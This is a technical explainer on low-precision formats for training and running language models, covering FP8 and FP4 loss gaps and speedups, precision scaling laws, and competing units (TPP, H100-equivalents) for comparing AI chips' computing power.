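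The largest FP4 value is 6, so if a block's largest value is 9, NVFP4 can divide the block by 1.5, store the 9 as a 6 and recover it exactly (leaving aside the FP32 scale). MXFP4 has to divide by 1 or 2. Dividing by 1 clips the 9 to 6, and dividing by 2 gives 4.5, which rounds to 4 and comes back as 8. Both formats lose small values. At a scale of 1.5, magnitudes below 0.375 round to zero, so one large value can cause many of its neighbors to round to zero, though smaller blocks limit how many.

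NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds three techniques, including a random Hadamard transform. The transform spreads large values over their neighbors by multiplying each run of 16 values by a matrix whose entries are all 1/4 or −1/4. For example, a 16 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of 4 or −4. The software transforms both inputs of the weight-gradient product, so the two transforms cancel out in the result.

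Stochastic rounding rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. A gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, so it is still 0.2 on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0. The last technique is to scale weights in square 16 × 16 blocks, because the gradient calculation reads the weight matrix by column instead of by row. With row-shaped blocks, the same weight would be rounded in two ways.

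Developers also leave sensitive layers in wider formats. In NVIDIA's tests, training diverged when every linear layer ran in FP4, and the company recommends keeping about 15% of the network, mostly at the end, in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that follows this advice and also keeps its attention projections and embedding layers in BF16. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with an improved recipe, training an 8-billion-parameter model with all its linear layers in FP4 diverged after 300 billion tokens. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), the final loss was 0.59% above the BF16 loss when the last four layers stayed in a wider format and 0.91% above it when they did not.

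There is at least one exception. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports training on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. Its developers then switched to BF16 for the final stage of training.

The exemptions limit how much a chip's FP4 peak can speed up a job. The B200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak. If 85% of the arithmetic runs at four times the BF16 rate and the rest runs at the BF16 rate, the job takes 0.85 ÷ 4 + 0.15 = 0.36 of the time it would take entirely at the BF16 rate, a speedup of 2.8 rather than 4. On the B300, whose FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak, the same split gives a speedup of 3.4.

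### Loss gaps and measured speedups

Training a model in FP8 instead of BF16 barely changes its loss. DeepSeek trained two test models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, in both formats, and the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. It then trained DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in FP8. DeepSeek's report gives only the theoretical speedup over BF16, a factor of two.

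The gaps for FP4 are larger. In a 2025 study, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The gap from an FP8 version stayed below 1% for most of the run and widened to just over 1.5% near the end, as the updates became smaller. Agrusa and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes. Their 8-billion-parameter model ended less than 1.2% above BF16, and their 30-billion-parameter model ended less than 0.81% above it. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.07%, which is too little to explain these gaps.

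Nemotron 3 Ultra has the smallest reported gap, below 0.4% on average, but NVIDIA measured it differently. Engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16, trained it on another 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with that of the FP4 run. They did not train a model in BF16 from the start, which might have been further ahead. The gap for the last copy shrank to 0.03%, but training diverged in both formats around that point, so this is weak evidence that FP4 had caught up.

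Few studies report how much time FP4 saves. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports both speed and loss for an 8-billion-parameter model. BF16 training processed 18,800 tokens per second per GPU, and NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software processed 27,600. Custom software that combined the rounding and packing of numbers with neighboring steps reached 37,900, about twice the BF16 speed. Dory1.0-4B's developers gained only about 20% in speed.

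| Source | Format (compared with) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap | Measured speedup | Ratio of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | FP8 (BF16) | 16 and 230 billion | 1.33 and 0.9 trillion | under 0.25% | not given | 2 |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 (FP8) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | about 1.5% | not given | 2–3 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 (BF16) | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | not given | 4–6 |
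| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 (BF16) | 30 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | not given | 4–6 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 (BF16) | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | not given | 4–6 |
| Hu | NVFP4 (BF16) | 8 billion | up to 160 billion | 1.34% | 1.47 | 4–6 |
| Hu | MXFP4 (BF16) | 8 billion | up to 160 billion | 2.11% | 1.98 | 4–6 |
| *Dory1.0-4B* | NVFP4 (BF16) | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | not given | 1.2 | 4–6 |

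The measured speedups fall far short of the ratio of peaks because much of a training step doesn't speed up. If FP4 makes matrix products four times as fast, a 20% gain means those products took up 22% of the original time, or that scaling and packing the numbers used up part of the saving. *Quartet II* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.85 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU. With FP4, the operations it doesn't affect took up about 60% of the running time. That share should fall as models grow.

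### What a loss gap costs

Closing a gap of one percentage point in loss can take a lot of computation. In its 2025 study, NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in both FP4 formats. The final loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens, or 36% more training, to match NVFP4, so an MXFP4 operation was worth 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation.

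Applying the same price to Hu's results gives a rough net speedup for each recipe, assuming that the cost compounds with each further point.

| Recipe | Speedup over BF16 | Loss gap | Extra tokens to close it | Net speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, standard software | 1.47 | 1.34% | 51% | 0.97 |
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 31% | 1.10 |
| MXFP4, custom software | 1.98 | 2.11% | 91% | 1.03 |

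The estimate of the extra training needed to close the gap is probably too high for these runs. They covered at most 160 billion tokens, and a model gains more from additional text early in training than later. The true net speedups are therefore likely to be larger, though the extra training would still use up much of the time saved. Once that training is counted, the slowest recipe becomes the fastest.

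The gap can arguably be ignored, because people use models for tasks and task scores barely change. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% after NVFP4 training and 62.62% after FP8 training. While training Nemotron 3 Super, engineers tried switching from FP4 to an 8-bit format for 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the task scores didn't, so they kept the FP4 version.

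However, task scores are too noisy to show differences as small as those expected from a 1% loss gap. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same training run three times, the MMLU-Pro scores of their 8-billion-parameter model varied by almost 10% of their value. The 12-billion-parameter model also did worse on coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%, which NVIDIA suspects is noise. Loss is a better basis for an exchange rate because a 1% difference in loss can be measured.

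Developers can also reduce the gap by finishing training in a wider format, as NVIDIA's 2025 study recommends when loss is critical, but this gives up part of the speedup. Dory1.0-4B's schedule has 6 trillion training tokens, about a quarter of them in BF16, so a 20% speedup on the rest is only about 14% overall.

### Bits as a substitute for parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, derived an exchange rate between bits and operations. They started from a standard formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

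L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the data grows, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. Kumar and colleagues proposed that a model trained with fewer bits behaves like a smaller model, so they replaced N with an effective parameter count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

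P is the number of bits, and γ determines how quickly the benefit of extra bits shrinks. The term is cubed because weights, activations and the stored values used in attention each contribute a factor. The full version gives each factor its own γ and a small offset.

By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, the gradients of 7% of its parameters were exactly zero, and NVIDIA believes that FP4 rounding contributed. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16. When a weight's gradient is zero, the current batch contributes nothing to its update, so for that batch the model has fewer parameters to train.

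Kumar and colleagues fitted their constants to 465 training runs. The main runs trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. Putting all their constants into the full formula gives the effective parameter counts in the table. Because the number of operations in training is proportional to N × D, a model that needs 20% more parameters to reach a given loss on the same data also needs 20% more operations. The last column assumes, as they do, that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits.

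| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Operations for the same loss | Value of one operation | Cost for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 1.30 |

On these figures, 8-bit training takes 40% less computing time than 16-bit training, while 4-bit training takes 30% more. Kumar and colleagues put the best choice at 7–8 bits, whatever the total compute budget. Whether FP4 saves time depends partly on the hardware, though. On a B300, a 4-bit operation takes a sixth of the time of a 16-bit one instead of a quarter, so by the same formula 4-bit training takes 13% less computing time than 16-bit training.

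The value of 0.19 is almost certainly too low for a modern FP4 operation. Kumar and colleagues simulated integer formats and used a single scale factor for each matrix of activations. In their formula, 4-bit activations alone reduce the effective parameters to a third, whereas 4-bit weights alone reduce them to 70%. Block scaling directly addresses the loss from activations, which is the largest. Their tests of floating-point formats matched the formula well at higher precisions, but at 4 bits the floating-point and integer results began to differ noticeably. However, they rounded only the forward pass, while real FP4 training also rounds the numbers in both gradient products, which would push the value down.

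The formula agrees better with recent results than the 0.19 suggests. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, it predicts that 4-bit training ends with a loss about 2.3% higher than 16-bit training. NVIDIA measured gaps of about 2.5% for MXFP4 and 1.5% for NVFP4 at that size. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula's constants come from much smaller models and different data. Still, it shows that a modest increase in loss can accompany a large drop in effective parameters. In a big model, the parameter term is already a small part of the loss, so even doubling that term raises the loss by only a few percent.

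### Later precision laws

Other researchers have kept the idea of effective parameters but changed the numbers. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate multiplier for each bit width. With a better rounding method, it finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits instead of 7–8. Four bits did slightly better than three and consistently better than anything higher. Those bit counts apply to weights and activations but not to gradients, so the result doesn't show that 4 bits is best for all the arithmetic in training. For models with low-bit weights, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps a saturating curve like Kumar and colleagues' and includes the storage for block scales in the bit count.

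A low-precision operation may also count for less as training gets longer. According to *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025), a model of a given size trained at low precision has fewer effective parameters the more data it trains on. Kumar and colleagues similarly find that when the model's size is fixed in advance, the best number of bits rises with the logarithm of the compute budget. This matters because developers often train small models on far more data than the compute-optimal amount, which is usually taken to be 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

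The theoretical paper *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyzes a simplified training process with stochastic rounding. It finds that the error can keep falling at low precision as long as the model and the training time keep growing, but that it may fall more slowly with compute, depending on which step does the rounding. If the error also falls more slowly in language models, no single conversion rate between low- and high-precision operations is right at every scale, and results from small models overstate how much a low-precision operation should count.

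### A rate for training

Loss gaps give higher exchange rates than Kumar and colleagues' formula. At 36% more tokens per percentage point, closing DeepSeek's 0.25% gap takes 8% more training, which values an FP8 operation at 0.93. The formula gives 0.83, so 0.9 is a reasonable middle value. For NVFP4, gaps between 0.4% and 1.5% give values from 0.88 down to 0.63. The lower half of that range is safer, because the 0.4% comes from NVIDIA's indirect comparison and because closing a gap takes more extra text late in a long run. A value of 0.7 is defensible, but it relies on a single measurement of how many extra tokens it takes to close a one-point gap, so an analyst should check whether their conclusion holds at 0.5 and at 1.

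These values apply to a whole training run, including the layers that stay in BF16. A B200 that gains a factor of 2.8 from FP4 therefore gains a factor of about 1.9 after the correction. This is equivalent to 4,300 trillion FP16 operations per second, rather than the 9,000 trillion on its specification sheet. FP8 gives the B200 a factor of about 1.8 with less risk. On a B300, FP4 gives a factor of about 2.4. All these figures are upper limits because they leave out attention, element-by-element work and the time spent on rounding.

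### Why inference needs fewer bits

Running a trained model takes less precision than training it, because the weights no longer change and there are no tiny updates or gradients to preserve. Developers can also convert a trained model to a lower-precision format, test it, and keep the original if the results are poor.

Converting a model to NVFP4 can have little effect on its benchmark scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that one model's BF16 and NVFP4 versions both score 52.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. With NVFP4, the score falls from 76.5% to 75.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. It rises from 17.2% to 19.1% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, which suggests that some of these changes are noise. The conversion can also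 change how much text a model generates, and each extra token uses up part of the time saved. The NVFP4 version produced 9% more tokens per task on one coding test and 9% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

An exchange rate close to 1 is therefore reasonable for FP4 inference if tests of the particular model show no important drop in quality. This may not hold for every model. Kumar and colleagues found that the damage from converting a finished model to lower precision grows with the amount of training data and rises steeply as bits are removed. With their constants, each bit removed multiplies the added loss by about 5.4, and ten times as much training data multiplies it by about 3.2. Eventually, more training data makes the converted model worse. At 8 bits this would take an unrealistic amount of data, but for heavily trained models the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits. Models trained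 in low precision suffer less from conversion.

Shorter formats also help in inference when memory speed is the limit, as it often is when a chip generates text for a few users at a time. The model then runs faster with 4-bit weights even if the chip converts them to 16 bits before multiplying. NVIDIA's speed tests of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, used 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. A chip running a "4-bit model" may therefore not be doing 4-bit operations, and the model's speed is weak evidence of the value of the chip's FP4 peak.

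### How far bit widths can fall

Strong public evidence supports training at scale with as few as 4 bits, but only with the exemptions and wider sums described above. Tests of narrower formats are much smaller. *QuEST* trained models stably with 1-bit weights and activations. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that runs with 3-bit activations often diverged, although 3-bit weights did not cause this problem. These results suggest that the limit depends as much on the rounding method as on the number of bits.

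Short experiments are a poor guide to where the limit lies. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of FP4 recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. A 2-bit method that works for a few billion tokens could still fail in a run a thousand times as long.

Even if narrower formats succeed, the remaining gains are limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible, from 4 bits to 1. The scale factors also don't shrink with the values. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, a 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per value, a 2-bit format 2.5 and a 1-bit format 1.5, so the last two halvings would reduce storage by a factor of three instead of four.

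## Choosing one unit for chips with different formats

An exchange rate converts between two formats, but ranking dozens of chips or adding up a company's total computing power also requires one unit that fits every chip. Analysts use at least six such units, and the choice can affect the result more than any error in the chips' specifications. Depending on the unit, the measured change in performance from the A100 (2020) to the B300 (2025) ranges from a 93% loss to a 43-fold gain.

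### FP32 on general-purpose cores

The FP32 rate has the longest record. Epoch AI's table of chip performance has FP32 figures going back to NVIDIA's GTX 280, a 2008 graphics card, while its 16-bit tensor figures begin in 2017. FP32 has meant the same thing throughout, so new formats can't inflate the series. The FP32 rate is also a fair measure for work that can't use matrix units.

Comparing chips by FP32 performance leaves out the circuits that do almost all of a neural network's arithmetic. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that NVIDIA concentrated on tensor performance and data movement when it designed the A100, and raised FP32 and FP64 performance only slightly. The FP32 peak rose 24% from the V100, from 15.7 trillion to 19.5 trillion operations per second, while the 16-bit tensor peak rose 2.5-fold. FP32 also leaves out some chips. Google's first TPU appears in the table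 only under INT8, and its TPU v4 only under INT8 and 16-bit tensor operations.

Rankings can therefore reverse between FP32 and tensor formats. These are Epoch AI's figures for seven chips, in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | FP32, general-purpose cores | 16-bit tensor | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 16 | 120 | not listed |
| NVIDIA L40 (2022) | 91 | 180 | 360 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 67 | 990 | 2,000 |
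| AMD MI300X (2023) | 160 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Intel Gaudi3 (2024) | 14 | 1,700 | not listed |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 62 | 2,200 | 4,500 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 80 | 2,500 | 160 |

The L40, a card designed partly for graphics, is 36% faster than the H100 in FP32 but has only 18% of the H100's rate in 16-bit tensor operations. Gaudi3 comes last in FP32, behind the V100, which is seven years older, but it comes third in 16-bit tensor operations, at 1.7 times the H100's rate and about 14 times the V100's.

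In FP32, the B200 is slower than the H100 if an analyst uses the figure of 62 trillion operations per second, but 12% faster if they use NVIDIA's own figure of 75 trillion, which is the safer choice.

### Tensor operations in one fixed format

Measuring 16-bit tensor operations per second avoids most of these problems. It measures the speed of the circuits that do the computation, chips from most manufacturers support these operations, and developers have trained models with them for years. But a 16-bit unit doesn't reflect improvements made only to shorter formats. It shows no gain from the B200 to the B300, and it leaves out the H100's FP8 mode, which doubled the rate for developers who could use it.

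An 8-bit unit reflects the speed gain from FP8, but it has to count both FP8 and INT8 operations. The A100 supports INT8 but not FP8, and NVIDIA cut back the INT8 circuits in the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) to make room for FP4. Measured in INT8 alone, the B300 is slower than the RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 gaming card that Epoch AI lists at 230 trillion operations per second.

Some chips also run no faster at 8 bits than at 16. The TPU v4 peaks at about 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, which is almost 90% of the A100's peak at 16 bits but less than half of its peak at 8 bits.

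### The best rate at a given width

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare GPUs at a fixed number of bits, using the rate of each GPU's fastest circuit for numbers of that length. Their 16-bit series uses tensor cores from the V100 onward and general-purpose cores for the P100. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the series uses FP32 rates for those earlier chips. It therefore tracks the best rate a buyer could get each year. They argue that tensor and ordinary operations belong in one series because separating them hides the gain from moving work to tensor cores.

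A series that combines formats jumps whenever a new kind of circuit arrives, and the jump may not apply to every program. The 32-bit series counts TF32 as FP32, so its rate rises tenfold from the V100 to the A100, from 15.7 trillion to 156 trillion operations per second, even though the general-purpose cores gained only 24%. TF32 has the precision of FP16, so a simulation that needs FP32's full precision gets only the 24% gain.

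Del Sozzo and colleagues average each GPU's FP16, FP32 and FP64 peaks to pick the top GPU of each year. This average is a reasonable way to identify a flagship but would make a poor unit, because the highest of the three rates dominates it. From the B200 to the B300, the FP64 peak falls by 96% but the average falls by only 1%.

### The lowest supported format

Manufacturers tend to compare chips by each one's rate in its shortest format. In its technical post on Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA lists the chip at 15 petaflops of dense FP4 and calls this 7.5 times the H100's rate. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so the comparison uses its FP8 rate of 2 petaflops. In FP8 the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast, and the remaining factor of 3 comes from the switch to FP4.

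That factor is real for a customer whose model works well in FP4. For training, however, the unit overstates progress because it counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Past growth in this unit also can't be a guide to future growth, since designers have few bits left to remove.

### Total Processing Performance

Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers:

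TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions × bits per number

TPP is a chip's dense peak in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result. The H100 can do 989.5 trillion FP8 multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

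Companies applying for a US license to export AI chips must state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. Epoch AI also uses TPP, which it describes as "precision-normalized", to track how much performance a dollar buys.

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the format, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations. The argument for this weighting is that most chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The H100's FP16 peak is half its FP8 peak, so both formats give the same TPP, and a manufacturer can't double the result by quoting the shorter format. A new format raises TPP only if the chip's rate more than doubles each time the number of bits halves.

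US officials once replaced a measure that took short operations into account, composite theoretical performance, with one that counted only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more. According to a Federal Register notice, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the earlier measure failed to distinguish specialized supercomputers, which mattered more for national security, from systems built with cheap, widely available processors. Under the newer measure, a B300 would look weaker than an A100.

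### Testing TPP against circuits

If a chip's peak rate doubled whenever the number of bits halved, which is the assumption behind TPP, the peak rate multiplied by the number of bits would be the same in every format. The table lists that product for four chips, using the dense peak rates from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Format | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | none | 36,000 | 54,000 | 140,000 |
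| FP8 | 15,800 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 140,000 |
| INT8 | 15,800 | 36,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 |
| FP16 | 15,800 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
| TF32, counted as 32 bits | 15,800 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 64,000 |
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 2,100 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,200 |
| FP64 | 4,300 | 2,400 | 80 | 2,100 |

The H100 and B200 fit the assumption in every tensor format from 32 bits down, probably because of how numbers move around the chip. Wires that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit ones. Multiplier area can't explain the fit, because it alone would make an FP16 operation worth between seven and eight FP8 operations (121 one-bit products against 16). TF32 also supports the data-movement explanation. Its operation rate times its bit width matches the other formats only when each number counts as the 32 bits it occupies in memory, although the tensor core multiplies with just 19 of them.

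TPP describes the B300 and Rubin less well, because NVIDIA added circuits for the shorter formats. Rubin's TPP is 3.9 times the B200's, but its FP16 rate is only 1.8 times as high. A lab that trains in BF16 would get less than half the speedup that TPP implies. TPP doesn't track FP64 performance on any of the four chips, so it is no guide to how well they handle scientific computing. From the H100 to the B300, TPP rises 3.4-fold while the FP64 peak falls by 98%.

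### Testing TPP against models

Under TPP, an 8-bit operation counts as 0.5 of a 16-bit operation and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. Evidence from training supports higher weights, about 0.9 for FP8 and 0.7 for NVFP4, and for inference the weight is often close to 1. Kumar and colleagues' weight of 0.19 for 4-bit training is close to TPP's but almost certainly too low.

TPP therefore undervalues short formats wherever developers can use them. A lab that moves its training from BF16 to FP8 can get up to 1.8 times as much useful work from the same H100s, but each chip's TPP stays at 15,832. This stability helps regulators, who need a figure that depends only on the hardware, but it makes TPP less useful for estimating how much AI a stock of chips can train.

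### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips sold since 2022, defines it by dense 8-bit operations:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × dense 8-bit peak of each ÷ dense 8-bit peak of an H100

Google's TPU v7, also called Ironwood, has 2.3 times the H100's peak 8-bit performance, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch compares chips at 8 bits because it believes major labs now use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference.

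H100-equivalents make very large totals easier to picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The same total is about 3 × 10²² operations per second, which means little to most readers. But the unit is only a rescaled measure of peak 8-bit performance, so it has the same weaknesses as that measure.

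Converting chips to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed can undercount those whose 8-bit mode is no faster than their 16-bit mode. Epoch AI's sales data include about 263,000 TPU v4s, which count as 36,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.139 each. Measured by 16-bit speed, they would count as 73,000. AMD's MI250X has the same problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that another choice of format would change some ratios, but expects this to matter little in most cases because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. That reasoning is fair for the world total, in which TPU v4s are a tiny share, but not for an estimate of Google's computing power in early 2023.

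Huawei's chips are similarly hard to compare, because the company hasn't published an 8-bit peak for its Ascend 910C. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that it is about twice the 16-bit peak. On that assumption, 910Cs accounted for about 460,000 of Huawei's 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If the chip's 8-bit mode were no faster than its 16-bit mode, as on the TPU v4, Huawei's total would fall to about 300,000.

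The database leaves out FP4 as well. It uses each chip's highest rate in formats of 8 bits or more, so the B200 and the B300 both count as 2.53 H100-equivalents. That is 5,000 trillion operations per second, the rate of the faster versions in NVIDIA's rack systems. On HGX boards both chips reach 4,500 trillion, or 2.27 H100-equivalents, so the database overstates the performance of those versions by 11%.

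The reference chip needs defining too. Epoch AI's table lists the PCIe version of the H100 at 77% of the 16-bit rate of the SXM version, the usual reference. The H200 counts as one H100 because its peak arithmetic rate is the same, although NVIDIA lists it with 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth.

TPP and H100-equivalents can lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchase. In Epoch AI's price analysis, which uses TPP, a dollar spent on B300s in late 2025 bought 32% more performance than a dollar spent on B200s. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B300 cost $43,000 and a B200 cost $37,000. Both chips count as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so by that measure a dollar spent on B300s bought 14% less, and the difference between the two results comes entirely from FP4.

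### Four chips in every unit

The next table compares four NVIDIA data-center chips in all of these units. The rates are dense peaks in trillions of operations per second. The B200 and B300 figures are for HGX boards, except the B300's INT8 rate, which is for the GB300 version.

| Unit | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | B300 ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 75 | 3.8 |
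| 16-bit tensor | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 7.2 |
| INT8 tensor | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 165 | 0.26 |
| Best rate at 64 bits | 19.5 | 67 | 37 | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Best rate at 32 bits (TF32) | 156 | 495 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 7.2 |
| Best rate at 8 bits | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 7.2 |
| Lowest floating-point format | 312 (FP16) | 1,979 (FP8) | 9,000 (FP4) | 13,500 (FP4) | 43 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 10.8 |
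| H100-equivalents | 0.32 | 1 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 7.2 |

At 16 bits, the best rate is the tensor rate. With the faster GB300 version, the gains rise to 4.1 times in FP32, 8.0 times in 16-bit tensor operations, 12 times in TPP and 48 times in the lowest floating-point format.

The gain of 43 is the product of three factors. Tensor throughput at a fixed width rose 7.2-fold, partly because the B300 has two dies. NVIDIA also gave the B300 1.5 times the FP4 capacity that the usual doubling would provide. The remaining factor of 4 comes from counting a 4-bit operation on the B300 as equal to a 16-bit operation on the A100. TPP includes only the first two factors, while the 16-bit unit and H100-equivalents include only the first.

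The unit also affects when progress appears. From the H100 to the B200, the FP32 rate rose by 12%, the 16-bit rate by a factor of 2.3, and the rate in each chip's lowest-precision format by a factor of 4.5. From the B200 to the B300, TPP rose by half, while the FP32 rate and H100-equivalents didn't change.

### Matching the unit to the question

For training, the best starting point is the 16-bit tensor peak, because developers can use 16-bit formats without much concern about accuracy. If they train in a shorter format, an analyst can multiply that format's peak by the exchange rate. With an exchange rate of 0.9 for FP8, the B300 is equivalent to 4,050 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 13 times the A100's peak. With FP4, after allowing for the layers that stay in BF16, it is equivalent to about 5,400 trillion, or 17 times the A100's peak. These are upper limits, but they show that TPP's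 gain of 10.8 times is somewhat low for a lab that trains in short formats and that the lowest-format gain of 43 times is far too high.

For inference, the 8-bit peak is a sensible default, and the FP4 peak is better for models that developers have tested in FP4. The comparison should include integer formats because the A100 can run models in INT8. Using the A100's INT8 rate as the baseline, the B300's FP4 peak is a 22-fold gain rather than a 43-fold one. H100-equivalents work well for adding up a mixed stock of chips, as long as few of the chips do most of their work in FP4.

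No arithmetic unit is reliable for inference on its own, because memory often limits speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares racks of the two Blackwell generations running a large DeepSeek model. The newer rack costs 1.2 times as much per GPU-hour and has 1.5 times the FP4 peak. Its expected performance per dollar is therefore 1.25 times the older rack's based on FP4 peak, but 0.83 times based on H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.31 times, mainly because the extra memory allowed more efficient ways of dividing up the model. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates show a similar gap across the whole market, with capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year and 8-bit computing capacity growing 2.6-fold.

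For scientific computing, the best measure is the FP64 peak, given separately for general-purpose cores, tensor cores and emulation. Programs whose work can't be written as matrix products can use only the general-purpose cores. For simulations that tolerate 32-bit precision, the FP32 rate of the general-purpose cores is the better choice. It excludes tensor cores, which is an advantage in this case.

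A series that starts before 2017 has to compare chips with and without tensor cores. Using FP32 alone makes progress look too slow. Between NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 and the GB300, peak FP32 performance rose less than ninefold, whereas Epoch AI finds a roughly 200-fold increase in total processing performance (TPP). For AI, a chip's highest 16-bit rate is a better measure, with FP32 used for the oldest chips.

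TPP can also be used to compare chips that far back, but it rates older chips higher relative to newer ones. NVIDIA's M40 of 2015 had an FP32 peak of 6.8 trillion operations per second and no FP16 mode. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion in FP16, which is 18 times as fast if FP32 stands in for FP16 on the M40. TPP multiplies each rate by its bit length, so the M40 scores 6.8 × 32 = 218 and the V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000, about 9 times as much. The 18-fold gain is closer to what a developer experienced, because training a network on an M40 took about as many 32-bit operations as it would have taken 16-bit ones.

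## Correcting peak figures for what a chip delivers

A chip reaches its peak only if data arrives fast enough, the clock holds its boost speed and the software keeps every circuit busy. The shortfall ranges from about 5% to more than 99%, depending on the job. Anyone estimating how long a training run takes, or how many users a given number of chips can serve, has to correct for it.

### The roofline model

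Before a chip can multiply two matrices, it has to read them from memory. The roofline model compares the time this takes with the time the arithmetic takes and assumes that the slower of the two sets the pace:

attainable rate = the lesser of peak throughput and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves. The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a job must perform about 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295 operations per byte to keep the tensor cores busy. Below that threshold, memory bandwidth limits the job's speed.

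How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives the intensity of a matrix product. If B tokens pass through a layer with D inputs and F outputs, the chip does 2BDF operations. In 16-bit formats it moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, so

intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

When B is much smaller than D and F, this roughly equals B. A layer therefore needs about 300 tokens at a time to reach an H100's peak, whether they come from one text or many.

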